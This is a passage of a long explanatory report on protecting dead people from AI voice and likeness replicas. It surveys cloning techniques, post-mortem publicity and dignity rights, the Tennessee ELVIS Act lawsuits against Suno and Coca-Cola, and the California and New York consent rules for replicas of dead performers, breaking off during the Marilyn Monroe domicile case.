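# Protecting the identities of deceased people from generative AI impersonation

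## How the dead are imitated and what the law can protect

A digital replica is a highly realistic computer-generated voice or likeness that is readily identifiable as a particular person. Replicas of dead performers are older than the current AI boom. A replica of Tupac Shakur, who died in 1996, appeared on stage at the Coachella festival in 2012, and filmmakers used visual effects to complete Paul Walker's role in *Fast & Furious 7* after his death. *Digital replicas of the dead* (Kanatá, 2025) mentions both cases to make the point that generative AI (software that produces new sound, images or text on request) now does for a fraction of the cost what once took a major studio.

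People use generative AI to make new songs by dead singers, advertisements with dead actors, and chatbots that reply in the manner of a dead parent. Sometimes a family commissions the replica, but strangers also make them. Users of OpenAI's video app Sora, for example, produced clips of Martin Luther King Jr., and a lawsuit under Tennessee law concerns the voice of Elvis Presley. The dead cannot object, so protection requires that someone else has the right to act for them, that this right has not expired, and that there is a person or company they can take action against.

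### The raw material of a replica

A voice clone starts with a speech model that has learned how human voices work in general from a very large body of recordings. A short recording of one person adapts the model to that person's voice, and the user can then type words and get speech. Binker Cosen (2026), in *Illusions of Control*, reports that ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, asks for ten to thirty seconds of audio. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a speech-recognition study, puts the requirement for current systems at three to ten seconds. The system in that study needs so little audio from the individual because it had trained on 581,000 hours of data. A dead person's voicemail greeting may therefore be enough, and a recording artist's catalogue is far more than enough. Songs are often made slightly differently, with someone else singing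 and software changing the sound of the performance into the target voice.

Faces take a little more material. Software can produce limited movement from a single photograph. For a reusable video double, Binker Cosen cites a production guide that recommends fifteen to fifty photographs, or at least ten videos of ten seconds each, from which the system learns how the face and body move. Voice and face tools are also merging. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a video generator that needed hardly any modification to speak in a chosen person's voice from a short recording. On 674 test items from 30 speakers, it came closer to the real voices than five specialised cloning systems did. Users may not have to supply any material to imitate famous people. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, attributes Sora 2's convincing imitations of actors to the performances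 the model was trained on.

A memorial chatbot is a conversational system built to speak as a particular dead person, and it draws mostly on writing. CBS News (2026), in *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*, reported on start-ups that use emails along with photos and voice recordings. These chatbots vary widely in how closely they follow their sources. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, distinguish between services that play back or retrieve a person's own words and services that generate new replies. A user can in principle trace a retrieved answer to something the person said, but a generated reply may sound fluent and have no visible source.

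### What death changes

Companies that clone voices often check for consent. Binker Cosen lists one-time codes and acknowledgments that users read aloud, which help to show that the person giving permission is the person whose voice it is. A dead person cannot complete these checks, so a service for mourners has to take someone else's word, usually that of whoever uploads the recordings. That person may have the old voicemails because they are a widow or son, but being a relative does not settle whether they are allowed to clone the voice.

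Shi and DiFranzo audited the public pages of 93 products, of which 53 concerned dead humans and the rest were pet memorials or general tools for imitating a person. 82 of the 93 gave little information about consent or authority, or about how to object. Some companies may have better controls behind the login, which the audit did not cover, but a brother who objects to a chatbot would also see only the public pages.

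The dead are hard to protect through the courts because some legal claims don't survive them. *A Right to Be Left Dead* (Bartholomew, 2024) sorts American claims by what happens to them when a person dies. Claims about dignity, such as defamation and invasion of privacy, mostly end. Claims about misleading consumers continue, and property usually passes to heirs. The standard reason for ending dignity claims is that a dead person has no feelings to hurt or reputation to lose. New York's highest court took this view of privacy in 1895, and judges and textbook writers have repeated it ever since.

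Allen and Rothman (2024) argue in *Postmortem Privacy* that the rule has always had exceptions. American courts have let relatives sue in their own names over photographs of a corpse or the mistreatment of remains, and the Supreme Court refused to order the release of death-scene photographs of Vince Foster, a White House lawyer, because his family had its own interest in mourning him. But these exceptions mostly concern bodies and funerals, and relatives who sue over lies usually lose. In 1958 a California court rejected a claim by the sisters of a man who, according to a false magazine story, had died "a dope-sodden derelict". Invented speech in a cloned voice seems closer to the magazine story than to the photographs, so relatives who sue over it would probably lose too. Allen and Rothman do think claims might succeed in the worst cases, such as pornography or hateful remarks that the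 person never made.

Claims about misleading consumers survive a person's death because the consumers are still alive. In a case over Bob Marley merchandise, the court held that Marley's death did not bar the claim, which depended on whether buyers were likely to be confused. Such claims help an estate challenge a fake advertisement, but they help much less against a free video that nobody mistakes for an endorsement.

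### Property, dignity or no right

Many US states treat a dead person's identity as something close to property. Heirs can inherit this post-mortem right of publicity and usually sell or license it. The right is meant to control the identity's commercial value, so the rights holder (the heir, executor, trust or company entitled to authorise or forbid uses) does not have to show that a use was insulting. How long the right should last is disputed, and according to MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity*, several states are considering extending it from the current 10–20 years to as many as 100.

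Allen and Rothman object that a property right rewards unrelated companies for building portfolios of dead celebrities, but does little for families whose relative's name never had commercial value. They cite a 1978 case over Elvis Presley merchandise, in which the court upheld the rights of a company whose profits went largely to Presley's former manager.

In much of continental Europe the right protects dignity instead, and relatives enforce it. In Spain, as Kanatá explains, the person named in the will, or failing that a close relative or the state, may sue when a use threatens the dead person's dignity or memory, but none of them can forbid a use merely because it is commercial. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court rejected the Dalí Foundation's claim because the painter's will had not designated it for this role and because its complaint was purely economic. A tasteful car advertisement with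 a dead actor could therefore run without anyone's permission. Some dignity systems do cover commercial use. *Who Owns the Dead* (Pacheco da Silva, Feferbaum and Salgado, 2026) contrasts the French approach, which keeps dignity separate from commerce, with a German hybrid that recognizes both.

Britain has no specific right of either kind, for the living or the dead. Well-known people can sometimes sue for passing off, a claim against a trader who misleads the public about a connection with someone else. Ekaratne (2026), in *Undying approval*, thinks courts could extend this claim to images of the dead, but no case in England and Wales has yet dealt with the point. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a government report of March 2026 found existing copyright and performers' rights rules inadequate for digital replicas and raised the possibility of a new "personality right".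 SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) adds that ministers planned a consultation for the summer.

Having no legal right over a dead person's identity serves a purpose, because it leaves the dead available to everyone, much like books that are out of copyright. Novelists and comedians can portray them without permission, though so can advertisers. Other laws still apply, since fraud remains illegal and someone may own the copyright in the recordings that a clone draws on.

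### Whom protection would serve

The dead person is the obvious candidate for the victim of an imitation, but also the hardest to argue for. De Baets (2023), in *Posthumous dignity of dead persons*, holds that nobody can, strictly speaking, harm the dead, but that the dead have a dignity the living should respect. *Privacy law and the dead: a reappraisal, part II* draws on the philosopher David Boonin for a different view, that the later act wrongs the person who was once alive by frustrating a wish they had then.

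Allen and Rothman avoid the dispute by starting with living people, whom they call "future-decedents". Someone alive today may not want an advertiser to make a digital replica of them sing in 2060. This argument seems easier to defend because it doesn't depend on whether the dead have interests. However, it works best for people who left instructions, and even clear instructions can become outdated. Bartholomew notes that courts are wary of letting people exert control after death, partly because the dead cannot respond to new circumstances.

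If nobody knows what the dead person wanted, a relative will have to guess. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports that Kathleen Coleman, a Harvard classicist, raised this concern at an October panel. She worries that a living person who writes the script has total control over what the avatar says, however sure they are that the dead person would have said it.

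A family's grief is a more concrete reason for protection. A stranger's imitation of a child who has just died can cause real distress, and courts already treat mourning as private. But distress tends to fade, which supports a short-lived right. Relatives can also disagree, and one sister may commission a chatbot of the dead person that another cannot bear. It is hard to justify letting a company own a dead person's voice for a century by appealing to the family's grief.

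Judges have disagreed for decades about whether only a celebrity's heirs should profit from the celebrity's identity after death. In a 1982 case brought by the Martin Luther King, Jr. Center, Georgia's Supreme Court thought it unfair for anyone but the chosen heirs to benefit from a celebrity's death. Three years earlier, Justice Stanley Mosk of California had argued against the heirs because they had not earned the reward. Allen and Rothman add that without an exclusive right nobody would collect a windfall, because anyone could use the name.

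A convincing fake of a dead president can mislead voters whether or not the president's heirs agreed to it, so Rothman treats permission and deception as separate tests. The heirs' consent does not waive the public's interest in knowing what is real. Concern about deception is therefore a stronger argument for disclosure rules than for letting heirs inherit rights over a dead person's identity.

Protecting the dead from imitation can conflict with the freedom to depict history. Biographers, satirists and film-makers have always depicted dead people without permission, and heirs with a veto could block unflattering portrayals. Chief Justice Bird of California wanted heirs to control advertising and merchandise, but she rejected a claim over a biographical film about the silent-film star Rudolph Valentino. Rothman would likewise allow unauthorised fakes that tell creative stories about historical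 events, provided that the audience is not fooled. It can be hard to separate storytelling from deception. The makers of a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain had a synthetic voice speak lines that he never said, and they did not tell viewers.

### One song, from generator to listener

In 2023 "Heart on My Sleeve", an AI-generated song that imitated Drake and The Weeknd, became a hit. According to Rothman, people thought it was a real new release. Both artists were alive to object, but a singer who died twenty years ago could not object to a song made in their voice.

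The maker starts with the generator, the company whose tool produces the replica. That company could block the singer's name, compare the uploaded sample with a list of protected voices, or require proof that the estate agreed. These limits are the only kind of enforcement that can work before the song exists. They fail if the maker switches to a more permissive service or runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

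To reach streaming services, the maker then sends the file to a distributor, a business that delivers songs to them. The distributor can see the customer's account and the artist name, and it could ask for evidence when the name belongs to someone dead. If it refuses the song, the song stays off every service it supplies, at least until the maker tries another distributor. Video sites usually take uploads directly, without this check.

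The host, meaning the streaming service or video site, can run content matching, which automatically compares uploads with stored fingerprints of known recordings. This catches copies well, but a newly generated song is not a copy of any recording. To catch it, the host needs a reference for the singer's voice and a way to tell a clone from a tribute act or a natural soundalike.

Once the song is public, the estate can use notice and takedown, in which it complains to the host and the host removes the song. Some of the state bills that MultiState tracks would require takedown. Other laws encourage it through a safe harbour, which protects a host from liability if it meets set conditions such as prompt removal. Either way, the estate has to find each copy, and a singer with no active estate may have nobody to send the notice.

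Labeling a song's voice as synthetic addresses the deception of listeners. It does not remove the song, so it is little help to a widow who does not want the song to exist.

The estate can sue anyone along this route, and a court can award money as well as order removal. But the maker may be anonymous or abroad, and the estate must first show that some law gives it a claim. That often depends on the singer's domicile (legal permanent home) at death. A distributor or host will also argue that it only passed on what someone else made.

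## The Elvis Presley and Johnny Cash voice lawsuits under Tennessee law

According to AEI's *Generative AI Soundalikes and Publicity Rights* (2024), Tennessee was the first American state to bar the unauthorised use of generative AI to create a person's voice or likeness. The rights holders of two dead singers have sued under its law, the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act. Johnny Cash's trust sued Coca-Cola in November 2025 over an advertisement with a human tribute singer. A year later, Elvis Presley's rights holders sued Suno, whose software generates songs from typed descriptions. Neither case has produced a ruling.

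### What the ELVIS Act covers

Tennessee passed its first publicity statute in 1984, seven years after Presley died. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Tennessee*, a guide to the state's law, says the statute's main aim was to ensure that his publicity rights continued. It covered names, photographs and likenesses. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024) added voices, gave the law its present name and took effect on 1 July 2024.

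The Act defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation. The individual may be living or dead. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, noted that the voice rule is not limited to AI. *Suspicious Minds*, by the law firm Dickinson Wright, suggested that the rule might even apply to cover bands.

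Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024) sets out the full statute with the changes marked. Tennessee is one of the states that treat identity as property, and the right survives death even if the person never made money from it. Heirs or buyers hold it exclusively for ten years. After that, the right ends if someone proves two years without commercial use, but continued use extends it indefinitely.

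The 2024 amendment made continued use easier to show by counting the commercial availability of a recording or film in which the person is readily identifiable. Presley died in 1977 and Cash in 2003, so both are past the first ten years, but their records are still on sale. Right of Publicity Roadmap describes the wording as not entirely clear but suggests such rights could last indefinitely. A family with only voicemails and home videos would struggle to show any commercial use and could lose its protection twelve years after the death.

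Heirs, executors and buyers of the publicity right can sue. So can a record company that has an exclusive recording contract with the singer or an exclusive licence to distribute the singer's recordings, even if it does not own that right. Because the Act counts dead people as individuals, a record company could apparently sue on behalf of a dead singer whose heirs do nothing. But the Act does not let the company give permission on the heirs' behalf.

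A defendant can be liable in three ways. The advertising clause, from 1984, applies to anyone who knowingly uses a person's identity without consent to advertise or sell something or to raise funds. The publication clause, added in 2024, applies to anyone who makes a voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person, or the heirs of a dead person, did not authorise it. The tool clause, also added in 2024, applies to anyone who makes available software or a service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness, again knowing there was no authorisation.

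The publication clause greatly expands the old statute, which federal courts had confined to advertising and promotion. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap, that reading is no longer possible. A stranger who posts a song in a dead singer's voice could be liable even without selling anything. Courts can order the destruction of offending material and award the rights holder's losses plus the defendant's profits, and unauthorised use is also a misdemeanour. Federal courts have assumed that the Tennessee right falls outside Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what users post.

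The exemptions cover news, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses, but only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the use. A defendant whose use falls into one of these categories may therefore still have to win the constitutional argument. Films may portray people as themselves unless the film is meant to pass for an authentic recording and succeeds. This exemption covers only audiovisual works, so the makers of a film about Presley could rely on it, but someone who releases only a song could not. Newspapers and broadcasters that carry an unlawful advertisement are liable if they knew or reasonably should have known that the use was unauthorised.

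### Presley's rights holders against Suno

Elvis Presley Enterprises and others who control Presley's name, image and copyrights sued Suno on 6 November 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They rely on Tennessee law, probably because Presley's home was in Memphis when he died. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) lists claims under the ELVIS Act and for breach of Tennessee's judge-made right of publicity, copyright infringement, evasion of copy protection, and removal or alteration of copyright information. A second group, the Raleigh plaintiffs, controls the rights to hundreds of songs and added three samples of its own. Together the plaintiffs say Suno infringed the copyright in 859 works. Owners of Presley's intellectual property had already sued the AI company Anthropic on 23 October over the use of 274 songs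 to train models.

The publicity claim under judge-made law may fail early. A Tennessee appeals court recognised such a right in 1987, in another dispute over Presley's name, but federal courts have since held that the 1984 statute replaced it.

The plaintiffs' main evidence about the voice is nearly 50 recordings that they say came from Suno. They describe the voice on them as "readily identifiable" as Presley's, which is the Act's test. According to *엘비스 측 “수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위”* (송, 2026), a Korean report that draws on *Billboard* and *Variety*, the plaintiffs describe a rich tone, a velvety resonance and a carefully used vibrato. They also treat his ability to change his delivery between genres as part of what makes him recognisable. Suno could answer that thousands of people have imitated Presley, and that a listener who thinks of him may only be recognising a familiar way of singing.

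*Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want damages, an injunction and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. They also want a full record of the training data, according to So. Deleting the copies would not by itself stop an existing model from imitating Presley, because the model keeps what it learned from them. To stop the imitations, Suno would have to retrain the model or block the output.

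Most of the money at stake seems to come from the copyright claims. The ELVIS Act sets no fixed sum per song, so the plaintiffs would have to prove their losses or Suno's profits from the voice. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $129 million for 859 works. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that this suit and a separate one by owners of rights in Eminem's music together seek hundreds of millions of dollars in such damages.

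Suno replied that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and songs, and that outside companies help it screen uploaded audio and lyrics. The plaintiffs call the claim about blocking names plainly false and say that Suno was still producing imitations of Presley in October. If they are right, the filters don't work reliably, though that alone would not prove that Suno wanted the imitations. The Act has no safe harbour for a generator that tries to block them and fails. When Henderson's report appeared on 11 November, the suit was five days old and no judge had ruled on the claims.

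### Whether a music generator is a replica tool

The tool clause fits Suno poorly, though it seems written for AI companies. Someone who distributes a model trained only to sing as Presley would clearly meet the "primary purpose" condition. Suno's users can also ask for a birthday song or a jingle, and fifty recordings do not show that the service's main function is imitating Presley. A general voice-cloning company falls in between, because everything it produces imitates a particular person's voice, but that person changes with each customer.

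The enacted clause requires a "particular, identifiable" individual, which makes it harder to use against a tool that can imitate anyone. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the Act quotes a looser version, under which the tool only has to produce "an individual's" voice without authorisation.

Presley's side could argue that the part of Suno that responds to Presley's name is a separate tool whose only function is imitation, since the clause covers an "algorithm" as well as a "service". But almost any capability becomes "primary" if a court looks at it in isolation. Suno has also said publicly that it deliberately leaves artists' names out of the labels on its training data, which is evidence against imitation being its purpose. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* left open how courts would read the condition, and no ruling has settled it since. On the present wording, a court would probably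 find that a general music generator does not meet it.

The publication clause applies regardless of Suno's main purpose, so it gives Presley's side a stronger claim, though still not an easy one. One song could be enough if the voice is readily identifiable and Suno knowingly made it available without permission.

One question is whether the songs reached the public. A song that a single user hears in private may not count, but one with a public link probably does. Who requested the recordings would also matter, because if the plaintiffs' lawyers did, Suno could argue that nobody else would have heard them.

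Knowledge is harder to prove because Suno's software produces songs automatically, and no employee listens to each one and recognises Presley. Blocking artists' names arguably shows that Suno knows it lacks their permission, but not that it knew a particular song had his voice. The lawsuit itself may establish that knowledge for the recordings attached to it, if Suno keeps them available.

Suno also has defences even if the voice is unmistakable. A song is a form of expression, so it gets more First Amendment protection than an advertisement. Right of Publicity Roadmap also notes that several courts have held that federal copyright law overrides a Tennessee publicity claim that rests on the use of copyrighted works. Presley's side would be safer basing the voice claim on how the new songs sound and leaving the copying of old records to the copyright claims.

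### Licences for recordings and rights in a voice

Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* reports that the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other living musicians filed a proposed class action against Suno in Boston on 31 August 2026, over identity alone, with no copyright claim. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), they argue that the right to an identity stays with the performer no matter who owns the recordings, unless the performer licenses it separately.

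This matters for dead singers because their heirs often do not own the records. If a record company licensed a dead singer's whole catalogue to an AI company for training, the AI company would, on Isbell's theory, still need the heirs' permission to generate songs in that voice. The ELVIS Act supports this theory, since it names heirs and executors, not record companies, as the people who can authorise the use of a dead person's voice.

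The musicians answer the objection that their own lawyers made the test songs by saying that the tests only document a capability Suno had already built. That answer seems better for a claim about a tool than for a claim about publication, which depends on somebody making a voice available.

Some of their examples are about style more than voice. For Lowery's band, Camper Van Beethoven, they point to a song that Suno described as late-1980s alternative rock with touches of accordion and fiddle, a style any band could play. Their example for the blues musician Buddy Guy is closer to a claim about identity, because it concerns the timbre and phrasing of the singing. According to 송, Suno has told a court that there is nothing illegal about asking for a song in a particular artist's style. This is probably right as a general statement under the ELVIS Act, which protects a sound that listeners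 can attribute to one person, but it is no defence if the result is also recognisably that person's voice.

### The Cash trust against Coca-Cola

The Cash case was about a human singer, so it raised none of these difficulties about software. The John R. Cash Revocable Trust sued Coca-Cola in federal court in Nashville on 25 November 2025 over a commercial called "Go the Distance", which began airing during college football games that August. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer*, the trust said Coca-Cola's advertising agency had hired a Cash tribute performer so that the track would sound as close as possible to Cash. The performer, Shawn Barker, promotes a show called "The Man in Black". The trust had licensed Cash's voice for other advertisements, and it complained that Coca-Cola had never asked for a licence.

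These facts fit the advertising clause well. The company ran a commercial to sell drinks, and if the trust was right about the agency's instructions, the imitation was deliberate. The trust did not need the tool clause or the less tested publication clause. It also sued under Tennessee's consumer protection law and the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false endorsement, and said that some consumers had been confused.

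Coca-Cola answered the lawsuit on 8 May 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash ‘sound-alike’ claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit* reports that the company admitted running the commercial and agreed that the voice was not Cash's, but denied using a sound-alike. Coca-Cola argued that the trust had no standing to enforce the rights, that the First Amendment barred the claims, and that federal law overrode the Tennessee-law claims. American Songwriter's *Coca-Cola Denies Claims in Johnny Cash Estate Lawsuit* adds that the company asked the judge to dismiss the claims permanently and award it attorney fees.

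The likeness was open to argument even with a human singer. Saving Country Music's *Johnny Cash Estate Sues Coca-Cola Over New Ad* said the first part of the commercial certainly sounded like Cash, but the second half sounded more like Paul Cauthen, a living singer known for sounding like Cash. The Act does not specify how much of a recording has to be identifiable, or to whom. The trust had collected listeners' online comments as evidence. These may help show that people connected the voice with Cash, but people who comment online are not a representative sample of viewers.

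Callahan (2026) reports in *Johnny Cash Estate Reaches Final Verdict With Coca-Cola in Vocal Impersonation Lawsuit* that the two sides agreed in early December 2026 to dismiss the case with prejudice, which means that the trust cannot file it again. Despite the headline, there was no verdict. The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether Coca-Cola paid anything or the trust gave up.

### The older sound-alike cases

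Singers had won cases like this long before AI. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. The agency had permission to use the song, but in *Midler v. Ford* (1988) a federal appeals court held that this was not enough. Under California's judge-made law, a company that deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product takes something that belongs to the singer.

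Midler also sued under a California statute that protected a person's "voice", but she lost that claim because the court held that the statute covered only her actual voice, and the commercial used the other singer's. Tennessee's legislators closed this gap in the ELVIS Act by defining "voice" to include simulations.

In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same appeals court upheld most of a jury's award to Tom Waits over a radio commercial for corn chips. The agency had used a singer who was good at imitating Waits's gravelly voice, although Waits publicly opposed musicians appearing in advertisements. The judge told the jury that people who knew Waits's voice had to have believed he was singing, not just been reminded of him. The jury awarded $2 million in punitive damages and $375,000 in compensation, including $200,000 for hurt feelings. A dead singer's estate could not claim for hurt feelings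 in the same way.

*The Man In Black v. Coca Cola*, a podcast episode from the law firm Weintraub Tobin, illustrates how lawyers still start from these two cases. The Cash dispute closely resembled them, since it involved an advertiser, a famous voice and a hired imitator. Presley's dispute with Suno resembles them less because there is no hired singer, the songs are not advertisements, and the person who decides to imitate Presley may be a user rather than Suno itself. The two rulings also applied California law to living singers, so they can guide a court interpreting the Tennessee statute but do not bind it.

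### What a ruling would settle for AI voices

Because the Act treats all simulations alike, a ruling in the Cash case on how close Barker's singing had to be to Cash's would have applied equally to an AI voice clone. The judge might have followed the strict test from the Waits trial, under which listeners must believe they are hearing the real singer. Or he might have read "readily identifiable" more loosely, so that a song clearly labelled "AI-generated" could still break the law if everyone recognised the voice. Right of Publicity Roadmap describes it as unclear whether the Act covers imitations that do not sound authentic.

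Presley's case raises three questions that the Cash case could not have decided: whether a generator or its user makes a voice available, what a company knows about songs that its software produces automatically, and what "primary purpose" means. However, Suno could win or settle on the copyright claims first. A federal judge in California can also only predict how Tennessee's courts would read the statute, and those courts could later disagree.

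## Consent for replicas of dead performers in California and New York

California and New York now require consent before anyone puts a digital replica of a dead performer into most new films and recordings. California's rule took effect in January 2025 and New York's in December 2025. Before these rules, both states let heirs control the use of a dead performer's identity in advertising and merchandise but exempted nearly all films and songs.

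### California before the change

In 1979 California's Supreme Court decided *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures*, and some lawyers took the ruling to mean that a celebrity's publicity right ended at death. The legislature responded in 1984 with the statute that is now Civil Code § 3344.1. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) explains that the right originally lasted 50 years after death and that a 1999 amendment extended it to 70. James Dean, whom film-makers cast as a replica in 2019, died in 1955, so the 70-year term ended for him in 2025.

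The right belongs to the heirs of a "deceased personality", meaning anyone whose name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness had commercial value when they died, or because they died. The person need not have been a performer or appeared in an advertisement. In 2010, legislators added the provision for value that arises because of the death, which seems to cover a murder victim whose case became famous.

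Under the old law, heirs could sue over merchandise and advertising, but not over plays, books, films, television programmes or music. Legislators came close to changing this in 1999, after a federal court allowed a dance-lesson video to use clips of Fred Astaire. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), Astaire's widow and the Screen Actors Guild sponsored a bill that at one stage would have removed the exemption for works that digitally altered a dead person's image. The film studios objected, and the legislature dropped the clause.

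The exemption became more important once replicas were cheap to make. In January 2024 the estate of the comedian George Carlin sued a media company that had used AI to make an hour-long special called "I'm Glad I'm Dead". The company settled within months and agreed to take the special down, so no court ruled on whether the exemption covered it.

### What AB 1836 added

AB 1836, enacted in September 2024, created a separate claim for replicas. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 1836*, anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a replica of a deceased personality in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording needs prior consent. Without it, they owe the greater of $10,000 or the rights holder's actual losses. The text does not specify whether an estate can claim the $10,000 for each song or only once per defendant, which would make a large difference in a case against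 someone who uploads hundreds of songs.

An earlier draft covered only replicas that a layperson could not readily tell from the real voice or face. The final wording requires a replica to be highly realistic but does not require it to deceive anyone, so labelling it "made with AI" is not a defence.

The claim also does not depend on what the defendant knew, unlike in Tennessee. A film distributor could in principle owe $10,000 for a replica that it honestly believed the estate had licensed.

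Nobody needs consent to use a replica in news, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, or for fleeting uses. Film-makers may also portray a dead performer as themselves in a documentary, historical or biographical work, even a partly fictional one. They lose this exception if they intend to mislead people, and do mislead them, into thinking the work is an authentic recording in which the performer took part.

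SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and recording artists, sponsored the bill. It argued that families had no recourse when strangers used their relatives for profit, and that living artists would have to compete with clones of the dead. The bill does little to limit that competition, because heirs can license as many replicas as they like. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the bill protected no living person and served only people hoping to get rich from someone else's identity.

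The Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios, objected more narrowly to the draft's limiting its exceptions to uses that the First Amendment protects, as Tennessee's ELVIS Act does. The studios said this condition negated the benefit of the exceptions. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, agreed to remove it, which makes California's exceptions considerably more useful to a defendant than Tennessee's.

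### New York's two attempts

New York had no publicity right for the dead until 29 May 2021, when § 50-f of its Civil Rights Law took effect. Ochoa, in *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, called its rule on replicas the first of its kind in the nation, but the rule was easy to avoid. It applied only to a replica that played a fictional character in a scripted work or performed music live, and only if the public was likely to think the rights holder had authorised it. Even if the family objected, a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits and related advertisements was a complete defence.

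SAG-AFTRA (2025) urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign a stronger bill, S.8391, and she did so on 11 December 2025. The marked-up text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025) shows that the bill deleted the disclaimer defence and the requirement that a replica be likely to deceive, so disclosure no longer excuses an unauthorised replica of a dead performer. According to Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025), a second law signed the same day requires some advertisers to disclose AI-generated "synthetic performers".

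New York's amended rule applies to any audiovisual work or sound recording as well as to live music. Its definition of a replica nearly matches California's. The old definition excluded recordings that merely imitated a voice, so it arguably did not cover cloned singing. Ochoa thought legislators had added the exclusion to avoid a conflict with federal copyright law, which permits sound-alike recordings, so removing it may give defendants a new argument. Unlike California's rule, New York's applies only if the user knows that the performance is a replica and that the rights holder did not authorise it.

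The current text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*, protects two groups. The rule on advertising and merchandise covers any "deceased personality", meaning someone who was domiciled in New York at death and whose identity had commercial value then or because of the death. The rule on replicas covers only a "deceased performer", who must also have regularly acted, sung, danced or played an instrument for a living. In New York, the heirs of a basketball star could object to a fake shoe advertisement but not to a replica in a film, whereas in California they could object to both.

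The amendment also covers fewer performers. Previously any paid performer qualified, and Ochoa thought that even a street musician playing for tips would count. The new definition requires a performer to be a deceased personality too, so the identity must have had commercial value. This fixed a drafting problem, since the rules on ownership and duration had mentioned only personalities. But it probably excludes many session musicians and minor actors.

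In New York, a rights holder can recover the greater of $2,000 or actual losses, plus the user's profits and possibly punitive damages. The right lasts 40 years. The 2020 act applied only to people who died on or after 29 May 2021, and S.8391 did not change that clause. New York therefore appears to protect only performers who died in about the last five years.

S.8391 also reduced the protection from liability for services that show or sell other people's work. Previously, a service was protected if its terms did not authorise users to break the law. To keep that protection, it must now also remove a replica as soon as is feasible after the rights holder complains. The protection covers visual and audiovisual works but does not mention sound recordings, so a music service may be unable to rely on it.

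Both states kept an old sentence in their statutes that limits liability to uses in products or advertising. Ochoa pointed out that, read literally, it would limit New York's replica right to advertisements, though he expected courts to apply it only to the older right. Courts probably will, because otherwise the recent changes would achieve almost nothing, but studios' lawyers are likely to argue for the literal reading.

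### Who can give consent

People in both states can leave their publicity right to someone by will or trust, or sell it by contract while they are alive. A will that never mentions the right still transfers it to whoever receives the remainder of the estate. A manager or studio that bought the right during an actor's lifetime takes priority over the actor's family, and Ochoa worries that the buyer could enforce it against the family's wishes.

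If a performer left no will or contract transferring the right, California law determines who inherits it. A surviving spouse inherits all of it unless there are children or grandchildren, who then share half. Parents inherit only if there is no surviving spouse, child or grandchild. If no parent survives either, the right ends, even if the performer has surviving siblings.

In California, a replica of a dead performer requires consent from people who together own more than half of the rights to the performer's likeness. Suppose an actor leaves a widow and two daughters. The widow owns half, so the daughters can't license a replica without her. She can license one if either daughter agrees, even if the other objects. New York applies its ordinary inheritance rules and requires a 51% interest. Those who act must do so in good faith and give the other owners their share.

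Each state also keeps a public register of people who claim to be successors. A claimant files a form with the secretary of state, giving the date of death, the basis of the claim and the rights claimed, and the state posts it online. For anything that happened before registration, a successor cannot recover damages in California and cannot sue in New York. A family that registers three months after a replica song goes viral may have lost its claim for the period when most people heard the song.

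Film-makers can use the registers to start looking for the right person to ask for consent, but an entry shows only that someone has claimed the rights. A missing entry doesn't make a replica safe, because the heirs could register later and sue over continued use.

### Marilyn Monroe's two homes

New York's statute covers only people who were domiciled there when they died. California's has no such condition, but in 2002 a federal appeals court held that the law of the person's domicile applies anyway. The estate of Diana, Princess of Wales, lost that case because she had been domiciled in England, which did not recognise a right of publicity after death.

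Marilyn Monroe's domicile was harder to determine. She died in August 1962 in a house she had bought in Los Angeles that year, but she had kept her New York apartment and its staff. The appeals court's opinion in *Milton H. Greene Archives, Inc. v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* (Wardlaw, 2012) recounts how her executor used the apartment to avoid California taxes. He collected sworn statements from her secretary, housekeeper and friends that she regarded New York as her permanent home. California accepted this, and the estate paid the state only $777.63 in inheritance tax.

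The remainder of Monroe's estate went mostly to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg. His widow, Anna, later managed Marilyn Monroe LLC, the company that held it. In 2005 the company sued the archives of two photographers who had taken famous pictures of Monroe, claiming that it owned her publicity right and that the archives were selling the pictures without permission.

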